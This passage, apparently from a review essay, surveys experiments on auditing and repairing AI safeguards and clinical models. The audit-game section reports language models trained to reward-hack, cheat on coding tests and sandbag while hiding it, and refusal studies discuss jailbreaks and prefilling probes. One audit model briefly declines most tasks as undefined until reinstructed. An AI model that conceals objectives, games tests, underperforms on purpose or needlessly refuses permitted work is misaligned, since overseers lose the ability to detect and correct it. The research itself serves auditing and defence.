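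Steerling-8B could hardly do the task, which explains much of this. On the real messages, it flagged a third of the hazards and also a third of the harmless cases. It flagged 36% of the physician-written hazards. If it had chosen these at random, a second random attempt at the same rate would be expected to correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. The result for random concepts is close to that. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, notes that Steerling-8B is a base model, meaning that it has not been further trained to follow instructions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether editing concepts could repair a model that is good at triage.

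Basu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the named concepts contribute almost nothing to the output. They point out that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, though with 33,732 named concepts, that still leaves about 27 per case above 0.01. Their explanation is compatible with Guide Labs' report that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to each token, because the 84% includes the unknown concepts.

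The concepts Basu and colleagues edited had nearly the same average activation in detected hazards (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051), so an auditor who read those activations would not have learned why the model missed a case.

Nguyen's own test was more successful. Across 100 concepts and 2,000 generated texts, steering raised a judge's score for the presence of the chosen concept from 0.015 to 0.783, and text quality fell by 16%. Nguyen added concepts only at positions where the word was not yet fixed, while Basu and colleagues overrode them at every position. The tasks also differ. Adding the concept "tenant-landlord legal relations" produces a text about tenancy law, whereas a triage model has to judge whether a particular patient is in danger.

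### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Qwen has no built-in concepts, so Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to extract features from its middle layer. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average level in correctly detected cases, then to twice that level. Neither change corrected a missed hazard or made the model miss one it had previously detected. Changing random features had no effect either.

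The autoencoder was probably too poorly trained to provide a fair test. It learned 16,384 features from 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature, and all the activations came from the same 400 cases. On average, 1,455 features were active at once. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with the same number of features on 100 million tokens and allowed only 64 to be active at once. Some of the 3,695 features may also reflect the source of a case, since most hazards came from the physician and most harmless cases from patients.

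Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But a programming error that kept the change from reaching the model would also have produced their zeros. Testing a change known to alter the output would have ruled this out, but they report no such test.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) had better results with the same Qwen model in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Basu and colleagues state that no ready-made autoencoder was available for it, but Assogba and colleagues used a public one. They compared the features of the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, then shifted the features the jailbreak had altered towards their usual level. This made all four models they tested safer, including against kinds of jailbreak they had not used to choose the features. The main drawback was that the models followed instructions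 less well.

Strong protection often required changing tens or hundreds of features, which may be another reason 20 were not enough for triage. Assogba and colleagues also had an easier task than improving medical judgement. Their models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so steering only had to restore that behaviour.

### Moving activations along a direction

Basu and colleagues next used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into predictions of the next word. They checked how high words such as "911" and "ambulance" ranked in the predictions at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. Even at the last layer, these words ranked about 13,000th out of 152,064 possible tokens for detected hazards and about 16,000th for missed ones. The researchers conclude that Qwen's representation of hazards is spread across many activations. A simpler reason for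 the low ranks is also that replies rarely begin with "ambulance". The words ranked low even when Qwen went on to give the right advice, so their rank does little to explain a miss.

The most effective repair used the difference between two averages. Basu and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over the 65 detected hazards and over the 79 missed ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They scaled the resulting direction to a length of 1 and added it to the activations at the end of the prompt:

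new activations = old activations + α × direction

They did this at layer 22, calling it "activation patching", and at layer 23, calling it "truthfulness separator vector". The two methods are the same operation applied one layer apart, although "activation patching" usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
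|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to a naturally high level | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
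| Qwen, layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

At the highest strength, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 56%. The chosen direction clearly did better than a random one at α = 5, but the team ran out of computing time before it could test a random direction at α = 10.

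The gain may be smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues computed the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so it might correct fewer misses in new cases. The refined program also counts at least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards as detected, so some corrections may be changes in wording, for example from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Basu and colleagues argue that the faulty program does not bias the comparison because it scored the replies before and after steering in the same way, but the program would still count a change in wording alone as a correction.

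The paper also does not report how many false alarms steering caused. Steering Qwen towards urgent advice could easily make it flag some of the 216 harmless cases it had correctly let through, and a clinic would need to know how many before using the method.

These results give a rough estimate of the repair share in the theoretical argument's condition. In an opaque model, the best method repaired a net 15 of 79 misses (19%), after subtracting the four detections it lost. In Steerling-8B, which was interpretable by design, the repairs did more harm than good. Its named concepts did not make its failures easier to repair, but the model was close to guessing, so this result doesn't settle the dispute.

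### Recognising harm and refusing to help

When a model misses a hazard in triage, it may have failed to recognise the danger or failed to recommend the right action. Basu and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two failures well. Research on refusals has separated recognition from action more successfully. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Many researchers took this direction to represent harmfulness as well.

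Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness and refusal are two different signals inside a model. They recorded activations at two points in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and just before the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

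Strengthening either signal could make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone could not show what each signal represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For harmless requests, where the right answer is "No", strengthening the harm signal shifted the answers to "Certainly", while the models generally kept answering "No" when the refusal signal was strengthened. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because changing the harm signal changed the model's judgement.

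An auditor can use the two signals to sort failures by cause. When the models refused harmless requests, the harm signal was usually low, so the models had classified the requests correctly and the refusals had another cause. Many harmful requests that the models answered had a high harm signal, so recognition worked but did not lead to refusal. Some persuasively worded requests lowered the harm signal, so recognition failed.

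A signal derived from harmful requests might not respond to the message about the essay notes. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal differs between categories of risk. A school would need to derive a signal from examples of distress, including indirect ones, before it could use a low value to diagnose a missed hazard.

### Repairing the training data

Diagnosing a fault inside a model can also guide its repair through training. Shi and colleagues did this with reward models, which score a language model's responses during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one they rejected. If some of these preference labels are wrong, the reward model may favour unsafe responses, and people can't tell why from its scores.

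Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of two reward models and compared how active each feature was in preferred and rejected responses:

contrast = (preferred − rejected) / (preferred + rejected + C)

C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the largest contrasts were to safety. Shi and colleagues kept the 32 highest-rated features and used them to score about 102,000 pairs of responses. A low score meant that the preferred response looked no safer than the rejected one.

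Retraining without the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller reward model's score on a safety benchmark from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger one's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0 and 94.3. The features therefore identified pairs worth removing, although the gains were small and 4% was the best of the five amounts tested. Shi and colleagues did not measure whether a language model trained with the repaired reward model becomes safer.

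The names of the features can also mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but it was more active in the preferred responses. The feature may respond to refusals that mention the harm they decline to assist with. An auditor who relied on the name could conclude that the reward model favours harmful content.

This repair did not adjust activations while the model was running, so nobody has to find the right strength of adjustment for each message. But it does require the training data and the means to retrain the model. A school or regulator could report the fault, and the developer would have to fix it.

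### The probe as a separate alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe instead as an independent monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. This leaves the model's reply unchanged, so the probe cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The probe made 15 errors in total, so it must have caught at least 64 of the 79 hazards that Qwen missed by the original count, and at least 24 of the 39 that remain with the refined program. By comparison, the strongest steering corrected 19 of the 79.

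Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build an alarm of this kind, called Latent Guard. It compares the activations at the end of a request with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and classifies the request by which average they resemble more. It needs no second language model and finishes classifying the request before the reply begins. The table shows its accuracy on requests that each model had handled wrongly, followed by the accuracy of Llama Guard 3, an opaque guard model with 8 billion parameters.

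| Model | Harmful requests reworded persuasively | Plain harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.6% / 0.0% | 93.9% / 45.5% | 100% / 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0% / 6.8% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 78.5% / 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 75.0% / 17.8% | 54.6% / 59.4% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Latent Guard did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of the persuasive requests. On Qwen2, it also caught only 53.5% of harmful requests in jailbreak templates, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Each model has its own weaknesses, so the operator has to retest the safeguard after switching models.

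An alarm based on a model's internal harm signal can work even when the model complies with a harmful request, as long as the model detects the harm. In one test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models until they complied with harmful requests, and the harm signal hardly changed, so such an alarm would still have gone off. But if a model doesn't detect a hint of danger in a student's message, neither its reply nor a probe on its activations will reflect the hint. A separate guard model might still catch it.

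False alarms are the main drawback. If 10 of the triage probe's 15 errors were false alarms among the 256 harmless cases, the same rate would produce about 390 false alarms a month in the history tutor's 10,000 messages. The school would need its own labelled messages to choose a better threshold, because Basu and colleagues' figures come mostly from hazards that a physician made up.

It would also need access to the activations, and could then log the probe's score for every message. After a missed case, a counsellor could use that score as they would a logged score from OpenAI's moderation service, provided the school had already tested the probe on hints as indirect as the one about the essay notes.

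## Audit experiments with faults planted in advance

Basu and colleagues knew which hazards their triage models had missed but not why, so they couldn't check whether a diagnosis was correct. Planting the fault solves this problem. One team puts a known defect into a model, an auditor who doesn't know what it is examines the model with a set level of access, and someone scores the auditor's report against the defect. If auditors with more access find more planted faults, access improves diagnosis, and no other kind of experiment tests this so directly. The results also give part of the repair share in the theoretical argument's condition, because an auditor has to find a fault before anyone can fix it.

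A fair experiment also needs sound models. Without them, an auditor who reported every conceivable problem would get a perfect score.

### A blind audit of 32 clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how well a language model can audit other models from their outputs alone. Each audited model took 25 facts about a stroke patient, such as age and blood pressure, and estimated the risk of death, or of death or dependency, at six months. These models were not safeguards, and none of them processed text.

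Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a stroke trial of the 1990s. There were four kinds for each outcome: logistic regression, an additive model similar to the one for pneumonia, boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each by adding a function δ to its output:

flawed log-odds = original log-odds + δ(patient)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and lowering them by 1 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. In one copy, δ was −1 for a subgroup, such as patients over 75 with very high blood pressure, so the model underestimated their risk. In another, δ reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that older patients, for example, appeared to be at lower risk. In the last, δ made the log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

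The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could invent patients, send them to the model under audit and run calculations on the predictions, but it had no access to weights or files. It audited each of the 32 models three times. The prompt asked it to look for these three kinds of problem but didn't mention that any had been planted. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first run and had a program apply them.

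Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). Its three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models, of which it caught 23 (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

Liu and Yang also tested methods that used no language model. A script they wrote found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check described below. But they wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems in the same way as the check. They also had Astra and a human analyst each write a simpler formula to imitate every model. Astra's formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions and the analyst's 95.9%, but Astra's typically had 128 terms and the analyst's 42. Astra also listed relationships in the sound models that a doctor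 would not expect, and 11% of them held in later patients. A standard regression search produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, and 28% of those held.

Astra's other reports of problems were much less reliable. Of the 1,089 that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. To pass, a problem generally had to change the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average. Most of the failed reports described real but smaller problems, and some held only for certain patients. Another 164 (15% of the checkable reports) described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra reported the most problems in the additive models, which are readable by design, with 22.5 per run compared with 1.5 for logistic regression, because it reported the many small steps in their curves.

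Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, which would help readers with little time. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on sound models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem had no basis in the model. Suppose a regulator audits 100 models this way and 10 have a flaw as large as the planted ones. Astra would list the flaw first for about 9 of those 10, but it would also report at least one problem in about 79 of the 90 sound models. The regulator would need to check each report by querying the model again, which a program can do.

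### Whether seeing the weights helped

This experiment could not compare querying a flawed model with reading it, because the flaws were in an added function and not in the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had made that comparison on small neural networks trained to predict deaths from a type of brain haemorrhage in simulated patients. They planted relationships in the training data, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. One network learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home, so it underestimated the risk for this group, which made up about 4% of patients.

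| What Astra could use | Planted relationship found | Underestimated group found | False alarms on a sound network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and a calculator | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Predictions, weights and a calculator | 27 of 27 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Weights printed in the prompt, no calculator | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Showing Astra the weights made no measurable difference once it had a calculator. The last line gives its results for relationships in networks with 3,457 weights, while the calculator runs covered networks of up to 38,401 weights. Under a one-sentence instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually on the grounds that the question was mathematically undefined. A longer instruction to make reasonable choices and continue ended the refusals.

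Astra was worse at repairing faults than at diagnosing them. When it had to find the underestimated group itself, without a calculator, it edited the predictions for the wrong patients in all three runs. In another test, Liu and Yang told it which group to correct and asked it to raise that group's log-odds by exactly 1.6. Astra raised every patient's log-odds by 0.8 instead, because this kept the largest single error as small as possible. With a calculator and a stated tolerance, it raised the group's log-odds by about 1.5 but changed other patients' by about 0.2. A script that ran in 0.2 seconds did slightly better.

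The share of faults repaired is therefore lower than the share found, and experiments need to score the two separately. An operator who can't edit the weights can instead add a correction to the model's output for the affected group. This reverses the method Liu and Yang used to plant the stroke flaws.

### Auditing games with human teams

Auditors can easily explore a network with a few dozen inputs through queries, but a language model accepts almost any text, so they have to guess what to ask. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested human auditors on a language model with a hidden objective. The model had learned reward hacking (getting a high score from whatever grades it instead of doing the task well), and further training had taught it to conceal this. Teams with different levels of access looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of the four teams found it (Sheshadri,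 Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

The study also introduced a way to question such a model by making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. Four teams and one model are too few to measure how much each kind of access contributed, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the audit.

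*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with partners. A sandbagging model performs below its true ability in a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and three harmless ones with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The other team had 160 working hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones.

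In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the sandbagging model they had missed. But some harmless models also improved, and the team finished with two of five correct, the score it would have got by flagging every model. Probes had correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them.

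### AuditBench

Because human auditors are scarce, Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model agent, which can repeat the same audit many times. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as steering users towards emotional attachment or agreeing with them when they are wrong, would worry a school. The researchers trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then used a milder or a stronger form of further training to teach the model not to confess. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

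The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Wrong guesses were not penalised, and all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools all worked from outside:

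| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, which forces the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |

In all three, a second language model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same methods did no better than chat alone.

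Tools that read or changed the activations did not work as well. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. For models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3% because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

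Internal tools helped much more in some cases than they did on average. One model was biased against regulating AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Prefilling with varied prompts worked in 15 of 16. No internal tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent made this model write user messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

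In other cases, the agent had the evidence and didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A readable signal therefore improves diagnosis only when the auditor can use it to form the right hypothesis. A stronger agent might have done so here, and an experienced engineer probably would have.

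### How planted faults differ from natural ones

The stroke flaws that Liu and Yang planted were large, and the prompt named the kinds of problem to look for, but an auditor of a real safeguard has neither advantage.

Planting a fault in a language model can also leave traces that a natural fault would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models finetuned on narrow topics. They trained 20 on false facts and got the other 13, including some trained on bad medical advice, from other researchers. They ran each model and its original version on the same unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. They then added this difference to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. With the difference added, a model trained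 on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

A language model agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. But the traces probably exist because every training example concerns the same subject, since mixing in unrelated text removed most of the traces. Half of the conversations that Sheshadri and colleagues used for training were ordinary, which may be one reason internal tools helped so little with those models. Experiments with narrowly trained models can therefore overstate the value of internal access for faults that arise in broader training.

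Other features of these experiments make the auditor's task unusually hard. A team gave Taylor and colleagues' harmless models odd habits to fool the auditors, and accidental faults may be easier to find. The developer of a school tutor, for example, is unlikely to have trained its crisis classifier to evade an audit.

None of these experiments planted a fault in a guard model or crisis classifier. The faults planted in language models were also mostly things a model did, such as flattering users, whereas a safeguard that misses an indirect hint of suicide fails to do something. The closest match is the clinical model that underestimated a subgroup's risk, since a crisis classifier may give low scores to students who express distress indirectly. A more relevant experiment would use two copies of a crisis classifier, one of them trained without any farewell messages. Auditors with different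 levels of access would have to identify the faulty copy and the kind of message it missed.

### Refused topics and leaked words

Even when faults were not planted, auditors can sometimes check their findings against a known list. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) questioned models to find which topics they had been trained to refuse. They first tested their method on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers had published its safety training data, so the 36 topics it had learned to refuse were known.

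The method prefills the start of a list of forbidden topics, and the model continues it. A program removes duplicates, and the model then writes six requests about each new topic and tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the topic counts as refused and becomes a starting point for further questions. This found 30 of the 36 topics by the paper's breakdown (the abstract gives 31), while asking the model for a list found 28. The topics that both methods missed were mostly mild, such as a user sharing a dream. The gap between the methods was larger for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, where prefilling revealed refusals on Chinese politics that asking for a list did not.

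The method also uncovered a fault in a product from Perplexity, which had retrained DeepSeek's model to remove its political censorship. A fixed set of test questions had shown no problem, but Rager and colleagues found that a compressed version of the model still refused ten groups of political topics, while the uncompressed version refused none. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version but was serving the compressed one to customers, and it later fixed the problem. Comparing the two versions showed that compression had brought the refusals back, without anyone reading the weights. A hospital or school should therefore test the version it will use.

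Rager and colleagues examined models for undisclosed refusals, and every model declined requests about self-harm and suicide. A list of refused topics doesn't show why a model refuses them or whether it also offered help, which a counsellor would want to know. Rager and colleagues note that a refusal may be deliberate or an accidental result of training, and that telling the two apart requires the training data.

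Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, looked for a fault that nobody had planted, so they had no known answer to check their findings against. Using records of 1,956 spine operations, they trained a language model to predict from clinical notes which patients would go home the next day. Some notes already contained the plan, in phrases such as "likely home tomorrow", so the model could learn to repeat a doctor's decision instead of basing its prediction on the patient's condition.

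Cho and colleagues applied SHAP to the model and found that "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and words about timing ranked among the largest contributors to its predictions. They masked words that both ranked high and appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms, then retrained the model on the masked notes and left the test notes unchanged.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
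| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Brier score (average squared error of the predicted probabilities; lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained model identified 57 instead of 68, and its false predictions of discharge fell from about 43 to 29. The lower sensitivity may be a good sign, because the test notes still contained the leaked words, which would raise the score of a model that relied on them. The asthma pattern raised the pneumonia model's accuracy in the same misleading way.

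Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't mask random words for comparison, so some of the change may come from masking in general. Because the audit used a prepared list, it could only remove leaks that someone had anticipated. They say they kept notes from later days for some patients who stayed longer. Such notes could reveal that a patient had not gone home, which a list of discharge words would not catch.

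### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues claimed in 2024 that query access is insufficient for rigorous audits, based on a review of earlier research rather than an experiment with planted faults. One of their arguments is that a system has far too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor can find failures through queries but can't rule them out. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Queries can only produce examples, but the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this if no classifier could tell from its activations whether the user was liberal or conservative.

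For small prediction models, Liu and Yang's results contradict the claim. When a model had 25 inputs or fewer, Astra could vary each one and find nearly every large flaw, and seeing the weights did not help. A safeguard that reads free text has no such short list of inputs to vary.

AuditBench is harder to interpret. Questioning beat the internal tools, which is evidence against assuming that more access automatically makes an audit better. But even the best questioning tool failed in 42% of audits, so the result doesn't show that queries are enough. The best questioning tools also needed more than an ordinary user's access, since the auditor had to control the format of the prompt or the start of the reply (prefilling). Rager and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's programming interface allowed prefilling, while those for OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models did not. A school with only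 a chat window would be closer to the 35.5% success rate that the agent achieved by chatting.

The sandbagging game is the clearest support for Casper and colleagues' earlier argument that auditors should be able to train a model because this can reveal hidden abilities. In the game, training exposed the model that prompts and probes had missed. Casper and colleagues also argue that queries do little to help trace a fault to its source. Perplexity's case is a partial exception, because Rager and colleagues had two versions to compare. After the missed message about the essay notes, a school would need the developer's records to find out whether the guard's training data included any farewells.

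## Experiments with people who read model explanations

The auditors in those experiments were language models, or specialists who could spend many hours on a few models. A clinician or school counsellor usually has one case, a few minutes and whatever explanation the product displays. In tests by several research groups, such readers mostly did not catch more of a model's errors when they could see how it decided, although explanations can help in other ways.

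### A house-price formula that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants saw the features of a New York apartment and a model's predicted price, and then gave their own estimate. Some of them also saw how the model calculated its price:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

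Others saw the same model's predictions without the formula. Two more groups used a model with eight inputs instead of two, one group with the formula and one without. Everyone could see all eight features of each apartment.

The formula is interpretable by design, and the model uses nothing else to set a price. It has a visible fault, since it adds $350,000 for each bathroom however few bedrooms there are. To exploit this fault, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. A reader who understood the formula and noticed the odd layout should have estimated a much lower price.

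For ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model, and both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's mistaken price than people who didn't.

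The table gives this gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. A positive number means that people with a formula corrected the mistake less.

| Experiment | Gap |
|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2: the same prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3: participants estimated every price before they saw the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4: no warning about the odd layout | 0.37 |
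| 4: a warning about the odd layout | 0.00 (not significant) |

These effects are small to moderate. In the first experiment, the gap was roughly $37,000, while individual answers typically differed from the average by about $200,000. It is therefore less certain that showing the formula does harm than that it fails to help, which all four experiments support.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people, so they failed to notice the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because the gap disappeared when participants were warned that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap shrank by about half and was no longer significant. But a formula with two inputs is short, and the experiments don't rule out the possibility that people accept a price more easily once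 they can see where it comes from.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Clinicians, unlike people who price apartments online, have special knowledge that would help them catch a mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They diagnosed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

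One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, a post-hoc explanation colouring the parts of an X-ray that contributed most to the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

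Without a model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit of up to 7 points is therefore possible, but even that would leave clinicians performing worse than with no model. Most of the loss was in specificity, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, so the clinicians were mainly accepting diagnoses of conditions the patients didn't have.

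Jabbour told MDedge that the team had meant the faulty heatmaps to be obvious. The heatmaps pointed to the real fault, yet most of the harm remained. Ghassemi and colleagues had warned of a different problem, that explanation methods are too unreliable for decisions about individual patients. The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, so clinicians treating a real patient might examine the heatmaps more carefully or have less time to do so.

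### Physicians with advice from language models

Physicians can be misled by a language model's fluent advice even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of model output, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14.0 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

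This is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The trial shows how harmful bad advice can be, but it didn't vary the reasons given with the advice.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanations that came with a model's diagnoses. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's output, one as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, one as step-by-step reasoning, and one as a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each.

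| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no help | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |

The radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning because GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20 when it reasoned this way, and because they were somewhat more willing to accept its correct diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors, but the last column doesn't support this. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it, and the reasoning seems to reduce these errors only when compared with the list of five.

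The comparison is also uneven because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% without, and the reasoning had no significant effect. It did have an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so such ratings would not have revealed which format was dangerous.

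*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases. In the study, biased responses removed much of this benefit, and adding the model's chain of thought did not restore it.

Studies that test only correct advice can't show whether explanations help people recognize wrong advice. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations but showed participants no wrong advice. In such a study, any explanation that makes people trust the model more will seem helpful.

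### Teachers and tutors

The evidence on teachers is limited. The experiments below involved tutors and people who rate teaching, and none tested whether school staff can spot a wrong safety alert.

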